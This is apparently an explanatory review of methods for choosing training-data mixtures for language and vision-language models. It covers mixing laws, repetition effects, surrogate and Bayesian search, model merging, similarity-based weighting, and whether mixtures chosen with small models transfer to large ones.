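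The largest test by an outside group is in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026). They fitted several laws on small mixture-of-experts language models with at most 150 million active parameters, then trained a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active, on the mixture each law recommended. The best recipe that people had found by trying many on the large model itself had a weighted average score of 49.6% over seven text benchmarks. The mixture from the exponential law scored 51.9%, the one from Apple's law 52.6%, and the one from their own law, in which the effect of each kind of data depends on model size, 53.2%. Their law's lead over Apple's may be partly due to the experimental design, because they used most of its fitting budget on the smallest and largest of the small models, which they had found to work best,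 but spread the budget evenly for the other laws.

### Why such formulas fit

Predicting how a new mixture will perform is fairly easy. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in the conference version of *Data Mixing Laws* that weights always lie between 0 and 1, so a new mixture falls between mixtures already tried, and many formulas can interpolate between those. A low error on new mixtures at the same scale is therefore weak evidence that a formula has the right shape. Predicting results for a model ten times larger is a more demanding test.

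In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) tried to derive the shape from a theory. They treat each dataset as a list of skills, from very common to very rare. All datasets share the common skills, such as basic grammar, and each has its own rare ones. A model can hold only a limited number of skills, and training selects those that reduce the loss most. Raising the weight of code makes rare coding skills reduce the loss more, so they displace rare skills from other datasets. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same kind of competition for capacity between text, images and audio.

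If capacity were all that mattered, the best training mixture would be identical to the target. Training already minimises the loss weighted by h, so a developer who wants the lowest loss weighted half on code and half on prose would simply train on half of each. But Shukor and colleagues had calculated that the best mixture differs from the target unless the target is a single dataset. Dai and Zheng explain this with a second source of loss. A model learns a skill imprecisely if it has seen only a few examples, and this noise shrinks faster for some datasets than for others. Their formula adds the two:

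Lᵢ = cᵢ/xᵢ^bᵢ + Aᵢ/(Dhᵢ)^aᵢ + Eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the capacity that training gives dataset i, and it depends on all the weights. The noise term pushes the best mixture towards the datasets that are harder to learn.

They tested the theory on 64 text models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 datasets:

| Law | Average error on unseen mixtures | Fitted numbers for all 17 datasets |
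|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Ye and colleagues) | 6.99% | 323 |
| BiMix (Ge and colleagues) | 2.96% | 34 |
| Additive (Shukor and colleagues) | 2.21% | 595 |
| Capacity only (Dai and Zheng) | 2.06% | 51 |
| Capacity and noise (Dai and Zheng) | 1.53% | 85 |

With 17 datasets, the additive law has 35 parameters per target, fitted on fewer than 64 models. This may be why its error is much larger than in the four-dataset test.

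The theory also predicts how the best mixture changes with scale. Dai and Zheng fitted it only to models of 122 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, then used it to choose a mixture for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. That mixture performed as well as the one chosen by the additive law, although Shukor and colleagues had fitted their law to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. All of this evidence comes from text. The derivation assumes that rare skills don't overlap between datasets, but in simulations the formula stayed accurate when up to 40% of them overlapped. Captions and interleaved documents may overlap more than that because they can contain the same photographs.

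### When a dataset runs out

All the laws above assume an unlimited supply of fresh data from every dataset. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) dropped that assumption in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, which covers more than 2,000 training runs on text. Each mixture combined a small target dataset, such as 50 million tokens of German, with an unlimited supply of general text, such as English web pages.

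Let U be the number of unique target tokens and h the target's weight, so the repetition ratio is r = hD/U. The law replaces the token budget with an effective one:

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τ × U × φ(r)

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

Here φ(r) is the repetition function that Khandelwal and colleagues use, τ is the value of a target token relative to a general one, and γ adds a penalty that grows with the target's weight.

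The best number of repetitions rose with the token budget and reached 15 to 20, far above the usual advice of about four repetitions for a model trained on a single dataset. For the 50 million German tokens, the weight needed to reach that range was 9.5% with a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% with a 539-million-parameter one. Both weights give about 20 repetitions because the larger model trained on roughly five times as many tokens.

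Khandelwal and colleagues found almost no benefit from image data beyond two passes, which seems to contradict these numbers, but they were comparing repeated images with fresh ones. Sedova and colleagues asked what to do when there is no fresh German, and a model can still learn more German from a German page it has already seen than from a new English one. Differences between images and text, and between the two kinds of network, probably also affect the results.

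Ignoring repetition can waste much of a training run. Sedova and colleagues measured how much each law's recommended mixture wasted compared with always using the best mixture. The median was 26% for their law and 88% for a law that counts every repeated token as new, as the 2025 Apple laws do. Their law lost most of this advantage when they fitted it to small models and predicted the largest model's loss, where it explained 65% of the variation in the German loss, against 59% for the law that ignores repetition.

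When Wikipedia and scientific papers were both scarce, a wide range of repetition ratios again did almost as well as the best. Choosing the number of repetitions for each dataset separately, using the law for a single scarce dataset, gave a better mixture than searching over mixtures that kept the two in proportion to their sizes. A developer with small sets of chart questions and medical images might choose repetitions the same way, though the study didn't test this on images.

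### What the formulas leave out

Shukor and colleagues judged their multimodal mixtures by loss rather than benchmark scores. The two can disagree, as they did when Liew and colleagues changed the order of training. To address this, Li and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that predicts each benchmark score from a weighted sum of the losses on more than 200 validation sets, then choose the mixture that maximises the predicted scores. They have done this only for text benchmarks. No formula settles which targets a developer should choose.

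The laws also assume that the mixture stays the same throughout training, but developers change it from phase to phase. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates a mixing law repeatedly during training and adjusts the weights each time. When earlier methods had set the weights using shorter runs, adjusting them during the full run lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by up to 12 points. These models were also text-only.

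The multimodal experiment covered a narrow range of mixtures. Every data type had a weight of at least 10%, so the fit provides no direct evidence about a recipe with a smaller share of interleaved documents, like that of the DataComp-VLM reference model. The experiment also did not include instruction data, which makes up most of that recipe.

The number of datasets is the hardest limit to overcome. Shukor and colleagues fitted at most eight datasets at once, and three in the multimodal case. For the 160 datasets in the DataComp-VLM pool, the additive law would have 325 parameters to fit for each target, and the joint law would have 645.

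## How is a mixture found when there are dozens of datasets?

Training on every combination of weights in a grid is impractical with dozens of datasets because the number of combinations grows too fast. Five candidate values for each of 20 weights give 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, mixtures. If the weights must sum to 1 and vary in steps of 5 percentage points, there are still about 69 billion. If each proxy run took one GPU-hour, testing all 69 billion would take almost 800 years on 10,000 GPUs.

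Mixing laws avoid the grid, but every added dataset still calls for more training runs.

### Fitting a surrogate to proxy runs

RegMix, a 2024 method for language models, turns the search into a regression problem. As Chen and colleagues describe it, developers train proxy models on a sample of mixtures and record each one's validation loss. They then fit a surrogate model that predicts the loss from a mixture's weights. Most use LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second, so they can rank a huge number of untested mixtures and train the large model on the best.

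Decision trees can fit almost any shape, but their predictions are unreliable for mixtures unlike those already tested. RegMix also chooses all its test mixtures in advance, so many of the runs can end up testing poor mixtures.

Bayesian optimisation instead uses the results so far to choose each new test mixture. Its surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an untested mixture from the scores of tested ones and gives more influence to those with similar weights. It also estimates how far off the prediction might be, and this uncertainty grows with distance from the tested mixtures. The search program next trains on the candidate with the highest value of

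μ(h) + κσ(h),

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a mixture's favour. Suppose mixture A has a predicted score of 47 with an uncertainty of 1, and mixture B has 45 with an uncertainty of 4. With κ = 1 the values are 48 and 49, so the program tests B, which might turn out much better than predicted. With κ = 0.5 they are 47.5 and 47, and it tests A.

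Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *MixAtlas*, applied this method to the midtraining of vision-language models. They divided about 4 million training examples in two ways, one of which was by task. They used AI models to label a single collection of images for four tasks: detailed captioning, reading text, captioning with the positions of objects, and object detection. The fifth task used existing question-and-answer pairs.

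The other division was by image content. A CLIP encoder turned each image into a vector, and the vectors were sorted into ten clusters of similar images. People then looked at samples and named the clusters. One held charts and diagrams, another landscapes, and two consisted of stock photographs from the agencies Alamy and Shutterstock.

Combining the divisions by task and by image cluster would have given 50 weights to search over, so Wen and colleagues searched each division separately and kept the other's weights uniform. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter proxy models on 50 mixtures of tasks and 200 mixtures of image clusters, and scored each model by its average on ten benchmarks. They used the same candidate mixtures and number of runs for RegMix, then trained 7-billion-parameter models on the mixtures each method chose.

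### How much MixAtlas gained

Wen and colleagues report relative gains over the strongest baseline. With the language model Qwen2-7B, searching over tasks gained 8.5% (4.0 points) and searching over image clusters gained 17.6% (7.1 points). With its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 3.3% (1.7 points) and 1.0% (0.4 points).

Most of the 7.1-point gain comes from two benchmarks that involve reading text, DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) and TextVQA. MixAtlas's lead over RegMix totals 70.6 points across all ten benchmarks, and these two account for 52 of them.

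| Image-cluster search | Qwen2-7B, RegMix | Qwen2-7B, MixAtlas | Qwen2.5-7B, RegMix | Qwen2.5-7B, MixAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 15.8 | 46.9 | 24.1 | 46.8 |
| TextVQA | 30.0 | 50.9 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Average of the other eight | 44.4 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 46.8 |
| Average of all ten | 40.1 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 47.2 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, MixAtlas leads only because of DocVQA. Without that benchmark, RegMix averages 49.3 and MixAtlas 47.2.

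The jump on DocVQA is also hard to explain by the mixture. Qwen2-7B scored 3.5 with uniform weights and 46.9 with MixAtlas's weights, which increased the share of charts and diagrams, the cluster most like documents, only from 10% to 14.5%. A model that scores 3.5 may understand some documents but fail to answer in the expected form, so a small change in the data could have produced a large change in the score.

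There are other signs that something besides the mixture affected the results. As the paper describes them, the uniform baselines of the two searches should be the same mixture, with equal weights for all tasks and all clusters, but with Qwen2-7B one averages 46.7 and the other 37.2. In the image-cluster search, the MixAtlas models built on Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 score within 0.2 points of each other on eight of the ten benchmarks, while RegMix's scores for the two differ by as much as 21 points. The paper explains neither pattern, and the tables may contain a mistake.

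The task search gives better evidence. With Qwen2-7B, its mixture beat uniform weights on nine of the ten benchmarks, and the largest gain, on GQA (questions about everyday scenes), was only 30% of the total gain. The mixture was also far from uniform, with 56% captions that give object positions and 23% detailed captions.

Wen and colleagues also report that their mixtures reached the same training loss in about half as many steps. That doesn't show that the models learned faster, because a mixture with more predictable text has a lower training loss even if the model is no better.

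### Searching near a hand-made mixture

Poolside, a company that makes coding models, has used a surrogate on far more datasets. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, which sets the weights of more than 50 groups of text and code datasets. For each search, the team trained about 60 proxy models of 0.5 billion parameters, each on roughly 60 billion tokens.

Sixty runs are very few for setting more than 50 weights, because even a surrogate that only adds up each group's separate effect has more than 50 parameters to fit. Poolside made the problem manageable by starting from a mixture its researchers had designed by hand. It tested only mixtures close to that one, and its optimiser penalises candidates more the further they are from it. AutoMixer therefore improves a hand-designed mixture but would miss a better one that was very different.

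Poolside fitted a separate surrogate for each of five skills, including coding and mathematics, and maximised a weighted sum of their predictions. It then compared the resulting mixture with the hand-made one by training 3-billion-parameter models on 1.5 trillion tokens. The new mixture gave relative gains of 43% on the coding test HumanEval+ and 41% on the mathematics test GSM8K. Scores on coding benchmarks that the optimiser had not used also rose, by 16% to 39%. Scores on four commonsense and science tests fell by up to 6.8%, as might be expected when the optimiser mostly rewards coding.

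The search took about 2% as much compute as pretraining Laguna XS.2, measured as parameters multiplied by tokens. The sixty proxies trained on 60 billion tokens each, or 3.6 trillion in total. Laguna XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

### Splitting the problem in two

Another way to handle many datasets is to sort them into a few categories, weight the categories, and then divide each category's share among its datasets. DecoupleMix, by Xie and colleagues at ByteDance, takes this approach, with an AI model sorting the datasets into categories such as captions, reading text, science and mathematics, and text-only data.

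To set the category weights, the ByteDance team starts from the average of several published recipes and changes one weight at a time. The program rescales the other weights to keep the total at 100%, so if the mixture is 40% captions, 30% reading text and 30% general questions, lowering captions to 20% raises each of the others to 40%. The team tries several values for one category, keeps the best, moves to the next category, and repeats until the weights stop changing. With eight categories and five values for each, one round takes 40 runs, while testing every combination would take 390,625. The search can stop at a mixture that no single change improves, even if changing two weights together would.

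Xie and colleagues don't give the number of runs, but their computing figures suggest it was small. Training on 10 billion tokens took about 480 GPU-hours, so a search run on 2.5 billion would take about 120. They report using about 3,500 GPU-hours for all their experiments, enough for at most 29 such runs.

Dividing a category's share among its datasets takes no training runs. An AI judge reads 150 examples from each dataset and rates their quality and difficulty. The quality score gives the most weight to factual accuracy and the absence of invented details. The difficulty score favours examples that require outside knowledge or combining the image with the text. To check the judge, the team compared its ratings with those of three experts on ten examples. The rank correlations were 0.82 for quality and 0.75 for difficulty, where 1 means identical order. Ten examples are too few to show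 much about the judge's reliability across hundreds of datasets.

If sᵢ = αqᵢ + βdᵢ is the combined score for the quality qᵢ and difficulty dᵢ of dataset i, the weights within the category are those that maximise

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ − γ(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ).

The first part favours datasets with high scores. The second part is γ times the entropy of the weights. It is largest when all the weights are equal, so it keeps the highest-scoring dataset from getting all the weight. The weights must sum to 1, and each has an upper limit so that no more tokens are drawn from a dataset than it contains.

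Without the limits, the solution has a simple form. As in the earlier two-dataset example, the slope with respect to each weight must be the same at the maximum:

sᵢ − γ(ln wᵢ + 1) = constant.

Solving for the weight gives ln wᵢ = sᵢ/γ plus another constant, so wᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/γ). For three datasets, different values of γ give:

| Score | Weight at γ = 0.05 | Weight at γ = 0.2 | Weight at γ = 1 |
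|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98.2% | 66.5% | 40.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 24.5% | 32.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 9.0% | 26.9% |

At γ = 0.2, each 0.2 of extra score multiplies the weight by e, about 2.7. If the top dataset has only enough tokens for a 40% share, it gets 40%, and the other two split the remaining 60% in the same 2.7-to-1 ratio, getting 44% and 16%. The choice of γ, which the judge can't provide, can therefore matter as much as the scores.

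Xie and colleagues compared the method with proportional sampling on a 4-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the method scored 1.6 points higher with 2.5 billion training tokens, 2.0 points higher with 5 billion and 1.4 points higher with 10 billion.

An ablation at 2.5 billion tokens measured the effect of each step. Proportional sampling scored 56.6 on average. The new category weights raised the average to 57.1, and splitting each category according to the formula raised it to 58.2. A published recipe from another project, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, scored 57.0 without any search.

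Even the half-point gain from the category search is doubtful. PuzzleVQA, a test of abstract visual patterns, rose by 7.6 points, but the changes across all 16 benchmarks sum to only 7.0, so the other 15 were slightly worse on average. Scores on PuzzleVQA are also unstable, since the baseline's rose from 29.9 to 43.8 when the token budget doubled. The division within categories produced most of the gain, spread over more benchmarks.

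The formula also beat simpler ways of dividing a category. In runs on 1 billion tokens with fixed category weights, it averaged 48.7, compared with 47.1 for weights based on quality alone and 46.0 for weights proportional to size.

The results also depend on how developers group the data. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on text in which the same mixing method worked better when it weighted topics than when it weighted sources such as Wikipedia.

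### Merging models instead of training on each mixture

Most of the cost of a search comes from training a new model for every mixture. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Merging Unlocks Simple and Scalable Multimodal Data Mixture Optimization*, train one model per dataset group and average their parameters. To estimate the effect of a mixture with weights w₁ to wₖ, they compute

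θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ,

where θᵢ holds the parameters of the model trained only on group i. They then run the averaged model on the benchmarks. Testing another mixture takes another evaluation but no training. They use the averaged model only to rank mixtures, and train the final model on the mixture that ranks first.

Averaging works if each group's loss is shaped like a bowl near its own best parameters and all the bowls are equally steep. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the loss is lowest at 2 for group 1 and at 4 for group 2. A mixture of 25% group 1 and 75% group 2 then has its lowest loss at the weighted average, 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5. If group 2's bowl is three times as steep, the lowest point moves to 3.8, so the average is slightly off. The estimates can still rank the mixtures correctly.

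Berasi and colleagues tested this with 23 instruction datasets sorted into four groups: general questions, reading text, counting, and charts. They fine-tuned two families of pretrained vision-language models on 100,000 examples at a time. Across mixtures of two, three and four groups, the rank correlation between the averaged models and models trained on the real mixtures was 0.57 to 0.78.

The chosen mixtures were close to the best, but so were uniform weights. For the four larger tests, with all four groups, average scores over 14 benchmarks were:

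| Model | Uniform weights | Chosen by merging | Best mixture tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 65.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72.9 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

No method could have gained more than half a point here. With three groups, merging chose a mixture for Qwen2-VL-2B that was 0.3 points worse than uniform weights. The choice of mixture matters more when a developer cares about one skill. On OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, merging's mixture raised InternVL3.5-2B's score from 25.2 to 32.2, as high as any mixture tried. On VizWiz, the same procedure lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 62.0 to 58.5.

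Merging also needed fewer training runs than regression. For Qwen2-VL-2B, a regression surrogate needed 15 or 16 runs to rank mixtures as well as merging did with three or four. Training the single-group models on half the data barely changed the correlation when there were four groups, but training them on a tenth of the data reduced it to between 0.28 and 0.40.

These experiments cover only short fine-tuning runs, where all the models start from the same parameters and stay close to them. In pretraining, models trained on different data would probably move much further apart, and averaging them could fail. Dozens of datasets would also require dozens of models, and nobody has shown that the ranking stays reliable with that many.

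Chen and colleagues describe a related idea for text models, used in the MixMin and MDE methods. Developers train one model per dataset but average the models' predicted probabilities, not their parameters. The loss of the averaged predictions has a single lowest point as the weights change, so the best weights are easy to find. The method assumes that a model trained on a mixture predicts roughly what the weighted average of the separate models predicts, so it misses anything a model learns from combining datasets.

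### Weights from similarity alone

*MaD-Mix* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, EPFL, 2026) chooses weights without search runs. It passes examples from each dataset group through a partly trained model and averages the model's internal vectors, giving one text vector and one image vector per group. Its formula then raises the weight of groups whose vectors point in a direction the groups share.

For a single modality, let K be the table of similarities between the groups, so that Kᵢⱼ is the product of the vectors of groups i and j. The scores are

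S = K(K + λI)⁻¹1,

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and λ controls how much the formula discounts small differences. Group i's weight is proportional to exp(Sᵢ), the same exponential form as in DecoupleMix.

Suppose groups A and B are similar to each other (0.8), group C is only slightly similar to either (0.2), every group has a similarity of 1 with itself, and λ = 1. A and B each score 0.67 and C scores 0.57. The weights are then 34.5% each for A and B and 31% for C, so the unusual group gets only slightly less weight than the others.

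With images and text, the formula adds up the similarity tables and replaces the column of ones with the number of modalities in each group. Text-only data gets a 1 and image-text data a 2, so missing images don't count as a mismatch. It follows that a group's total score equals its number of modalities minus λ times a correction that depends on the similarities. When λ is very small, an image-text group therefore gets almost e times the weight of a text-only group, regardless of what the groups contain. A developer who relies on text to protect language skills would want to check the text-only share by hand.

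The EPFL team tested the formula on instruction tuning with five groups, one of them text-only. It computed the weights once, with the smaller of two models:

| Average of ten benchmarks | Uniform weights | Hand-tuned weights | MaD-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 38.7 | 39.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.7 |

Computing the weights took 0.6 GPU-hours, against 90 to train the smaller model and 620 to train the larger one. With a sixth group of video questions, MaD-Mix beat uniform weights by 0.8 and 1.5 points over twelve benchmarks. The gains are small but took almost no extra compute. The formula doesn't account for what the developer wants the model to do, so it would give the same weights for a chart-reading assistant as for a general one.

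### Changing the weights during training

The data a model needs may change as it learns, and a search for a fixed mixture doesn't account for this. DoReMi, a 2023 method for language models, was an early attempt to use signals from training itself. As Chen and colleagues describe it, developers first need a reference model that performs reasonably well. They then train a proxy model and regularly compute its excess loss on each dataset, which is its loss minus the reference model's. Datasets with a higher excess loss get more weight in the next steps. Finally, they average the weights over the proxy's training and use the result as a fixed mixture for the large model.

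DoReMi subtracts the reference loss because some data stays hard to predict however long a model trains. Suppose the proxy's loss is 2.7 on web pages and 1.3 on code, while the reference model's is 2.6 and 1.0. Weighting by raw loss would favour web pages. The excess loss is 0.1 for web pages and 0.3 for code, so DoReMi raises the weight of code, where the proxy has more room to improve. Changing the datasets or the model's architecture requires running the whole procedure again.

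Later methods adjust the weights while the large model trains, so they need no proxy. Chen and colleagues' survey shows that these methods differ in which data they give more weight. Online Data Mixing (ODM) favours datasets whose loss has recently fallen fastest, to get the most learning from each token. GRAPE favours those whose loss is falling slowest, to keep any dataset from falling behind.

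*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) redefines the datasets during training. In every pass over the data, its method, DoGraph, computes how each training example would change the model's parameters, groups examples with similar changes, and sets a weight for each group. Regrouping makes sense because a model responds very differently to web pages and scientific papers early in training, and these differences shrink later.

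On GPT-2 Medium, a small text model, DoGraph averaged 37.9% over nine benchmarks, compared with 36.5% for DoReMi, 35.7% for RegMix and 35.4% for uniform weights. Several of these benchmarks can't separate the methods. All the methods scored between 26% and 27.3% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and between 49% and 51% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. DoGraph also computes a separate adjustment for every example, which takes much more computation than an ordinary training step.

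A simpler method is to change the mixture on a fixed schedule. According to Chen and colleagues, the team behind mmBERT, a multilingual text model, raised the temperature used to sample languages from 1.43 to 2 and then to 3.33, so the languages' weights became more equal as training went on. Xie and colleagues at ByteDance mention RegMix-D, a 2026 extension of RegMix that chooses a schedule of mixtures instead of a single one.

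In multimodal pretraining, developers mostly change the mixture by hand from stage to stage. After the two stages described earlier, vivo AI Lab trained BlueLM-2.5-3B for a third stage of 1.3 trillion tokens to prepare it for longer inputs. In the last 0.6 trillion tokens, long texts and long reasoning examples made up more than 80% of the data. The team lowered the learning rate on a single schedule across all the stages, because raising it again at each change of mixture had hurt performance.

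The table compares the methods by the compute they need and their reported gains. The RegMix figures come from the MixAtlas tests and the DoReMi figures from the DoGraph tests. The gains can't be ranked because the models, benchmarks and baselines differ.

| Method | Training runs before the main one | Size of the test | Baseline | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 50 for five tasks, 200 for ten image clusters | 7 billion parameters | Uniform weights | −0.2 to +5.8 points |
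| MixAtlas | 50 for five tasks, 200 for ten image clusters | 7 billion parameters | Uniform weights | +4.0 to +10.0 points |
| AutoMixer | About 60 for more than 50 groups | 3 billion parameters, text and code | Hand-made mixture | −6.8% to +54% on single benchmarks |
| DecoupleMix | Not stated | 4 billion parameters | Weights proportional to size | +1.4 to +2.0 points |
| Model merging | One per group, with two to four groups | 2 to 8 billion parameters | Uniform weights | −0.3 to +0.5 points |
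| MaD-Mix | None | 0.5 and 7 billion parameters | Uniform weights | +0.7 to +1.5 points |
| DoReMi | A reference model and one proxy | GPT-2 Medium, text | Uniform weights | +1.1 points |
| DoGraph | None, but extra work during the main run | GPT-2 Medium, text | Uniform weights | +2.5 points |

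## Do mixtures chosen with small models stay best for large ones?

Most search methods train small models, or train on few tokens, and reuse the best mixture in a much larger run. This works only if mixtures rank in the same order at both scales. Wen and colleagues say the "key assumption" of MixAtlas is that the best mixture at 0.5 billion parameters will also be the best at 7 billion. They reason that the mixture weights determine which examples a model learns from, whatever its size.

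Papers that report a successful transfer often don't distinguish between two claims. The weak claim is that a mixture found with a small model beats some baseline on a large one, and the strong claim is that it is still the best mixture available. Suppose mixture A, mixture B and uniform weights score 50, 48 and 45 on a small proxy model, and 60, 63 and 57 on the large model. A beats uniform weights at both scales, so the weak claim holds. But a developer who trusts the proxy picks A, which scores 3 points lower than B on the large model. To discover that loss, the developer would have to train the large model on B as well, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

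### Mixtures that beat a baseline after transfer

Xie and colleagues searched for their category weights with a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.5 billion tokens, and these weights still beat proportional sampling at 5 and 10 billion tokens. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same mixture without searching again. It averaged 62.7 on 16 benchmarks, against 61.5 for proportional sampling with the same number of tokens, and scored higher on 13 of them.

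Xie and colleagues conclude that their ratios reflect "universal data properties", but at 32 billion parameters they compared those ratios only with proportional sampling. At the proxy scale, the category weights found by search beat the better of two published recipes by only 0.1 points, and that ranking could easily reverse on a larger model.

Much of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain may also be unrelated to the proxy. On the 4-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came from the AI judge's ratings, which don't depend on any training run.

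Wen and colleagues tested a larger jump in size, choosing mixtures with 0.5-billion-parameter models and using them to train 7-billion-parameter ones. Their mixtures had large leads with Qwen2-7B, but with the stronger Qwen2.5-7B the leads shrank to 1.7 points for task search and 0.4 points for image-cluster search. They suggest that a better base model gains from reweighting only on particular tasks. The small models were from the Qwen2 family, so the change of family may also have contributed.

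The smaller leads could be due to chance. RegMix's task mixture was close to uniform, yet it scored 0.2 points below uniform weights with Qwen2-7B and 2.7 points above them with Qwen2.5-7B. If two nearly identical mixtures can differ by 2.7 points, a lead of 1.7 is weak evidence. Wen and colleagues trained only three task mixtures at 7 billion parameters, after 50 proxy runs, and four image-cluster mixtures, after 200, so they couldn't check how well the proxy rankings of the other mixtures held at that size.

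### Mixtures that change places

In DataComp-VLM, Farina and colleagues compared mixtures on models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, with budgets of 6.25, 12.5 and 25 billion tokens. The instruction-heavy mixture was the worst at the smallest scale but the best at the medium and large ones. A developer who experimented only at the smallest scale would have rejected the kind of mixture that the project went on to recommend.

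Keh and colleagues had also seen the best share of captions shift with model size.

In text-only research, mixtures tuned at small scale also often fail to carry over to larger runs, a finding for which *AutoScale* (Kang et al., 2024) is a standard reference. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues looked for the cause in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). They mixed FineWeb, a web corpus so large that none of it repeated, with a small high-quality dataset such as WikiText, which contains 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They varied the mixture in steps of 5 percentage points and measured the loss on held-out text from the small dataset.

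Their results imply these best WikiText shares:

| Model parameters | Best share, 232 million training tokens | Best share, 3.74 billion training tokens | Passes over WikiText at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 100% | 75% | 24 |
| 124 million | 100% | 35% | 11 |
| 757 million | 90% | 15% | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 100% | 15% | 5 |

For the largest model, the best mixture at the full token budget is 85% web text, but the mixture chosen from a proxy run with a sixteenth of the tokens contains none. Choosing the mixture with a smaller model at the full budget would also be misleading, because the 30-million-parameter model does best with five times as much WikiText as the largest model.

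These shifts are a problem for formulas that leave model size out of the choice. In the additive law of Shukor and colleagues, neither model size nor token budget affects which mixture is best. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) gives a formula that lies between the additive law and the joint law, in which both matter. It combines three terms into a predicted loss: a floor, a model-size term and a term Φ, which is the only one that depends on the mixture. With hₖ for the weight of dataset k, Φ simplifies to

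Φ = b − β ln D − (γ₁h₁ ln(h₁D) + … + γₖhₖ ln(hₖD)),

where b and β are fitted numbers and each γ measures the extra value of one dataset for the benchmark. The number of parameters, N, doesn't appear, so the best mixture is the same for every model size. The token budget D does appear. Since ln(hₖD) = ln hₖ + ln D, a larger budget gives more influence to the sum of the γₖhₖ, which moves weight towards the datasets with the highest γ. Under this law, a developer can safely shrink the model but not the budget.

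The WikiText results contradict the part about model size. But the formula counts every token as new, so it may hold better when no dataset has to be repeated.

### Why the ranking changes

Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the shift in their experiments to repetition. A 1.17-billion-parameter model trained only on WikiText makes two passes through the dataset with 232 million tokens. With 3.74 billion tokens it would make 32 passes, long after the extra passes have stopped helping. In the German experiments of Sedova and colleagues, the best weight for the scarce German text fell as the token budget grew, which fits this pattern.

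Their remedy is to shrink the datasets along with the budget. If a developer keeps a sixteenth of each dataset's documents and trains on a sixteenth of the tokens, the repetition ratio is

(hD/16) / (U/16) = hD/U,

the same as in the full run, where U is the number of unique tokens in the dataset. With this change, one set of short runs came within 10 percentage points of the best WikiText share for the 1.17-billion-parameter model, compared with 85 points without it. For the 757-million-parameter model, the errors were 5 and 75 points. Replacing WikiText with 120 million tokens of PubMed abstracts gave similar results.

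The remedy increased the error from 25 to 55 points for the 30-million-parameter model. That model needs many passes over WikiText, and a sixteenth of the dataset, about 7 million tokens, is probably too little to learn from. With three datasets, short runs at one budget led to a choice of 85% web text for the 757-million-parameter model, but the best mixture had 65%. Adding runs at a second budget and extrapolating from both identified the best mixture.

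Zhou and colleagues knew of no published prediction method that accounts for how often each dataset is repeated, though the laws from Sedova and colleagues and from Khandelwal and colleagues now do. Repetition may be a worse problem for images, which lost most of their value after two passes in Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments. Xie and colleagues' method limits repetition by capping each dataset at the number of tokens it contains, which may be one reason the method's lead held up as the budget grew.

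Repetition probably doesn't explain the DataComp-VLM reversal. Repetition makes scarce data less attractive as the budget grows, whereas instruction data became more attractive. The budgets in that comparison were also less than half a per cent of the 6-trillion-token pool, so there was little need to repeat data.

A likelier explanation is that small or briefly trained models can't yet use hard data. A question about a chart teaches little to a model that can't make out the chart, while a caption helps it connect words to what the picture shows. Xie and colleagues trained their connector on 8 billion tokens of captioned images, more than the entire smallest budget in DataComp-VLM, so captions may still have been the most useful data for Farina and colleagues' smallest models. If so, instruction data should become the better choice sooner when the proxy starts from an already connected vision-language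 model, which a developer could test directly.

Mixtures near the best one can have such similar losses that errors in ranking them go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues resampled their validation text 10,000 times to see how precisely they had located the best mixture for the 1.17-billion-parameter model. They couldn't distinguish 15% WikiText from 20%, although 10% was clearly worse. In a separate test, changing the random seed moved the loss by up to 0.0085. The best three-dataset mixture for the 757-million-parameter model beat another by only 0.0052, so those two are effectively tied.

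When many mixtures are nearly tied, a proxy can rank the best five in the wrong order and the developer loses almost nothing. The weak claim is easy to confirm in this case, because any of the five will beat a poor baseline. The strong claim is almost impossible to confirm, but it matters less. The serious mistakes are those like the DataComp-VLM reversal, where the proxy would lead a developer to reject a whole type of mixture.

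### What a sound check costs

A developer can look for such mistakes by training the same mixtures at several scales, increasing both parameters and tokens each time. The mixtures should include the two that scored best with the proxy and at least one that is very different. The trend in the gap between two mixtures matters more than the gap at any one scale. If A leads B by 2.0 points at the smallest scale and by 0.9 at the next, B may well be ahead at the third, but results from the smallest scale alone would not show this trend.

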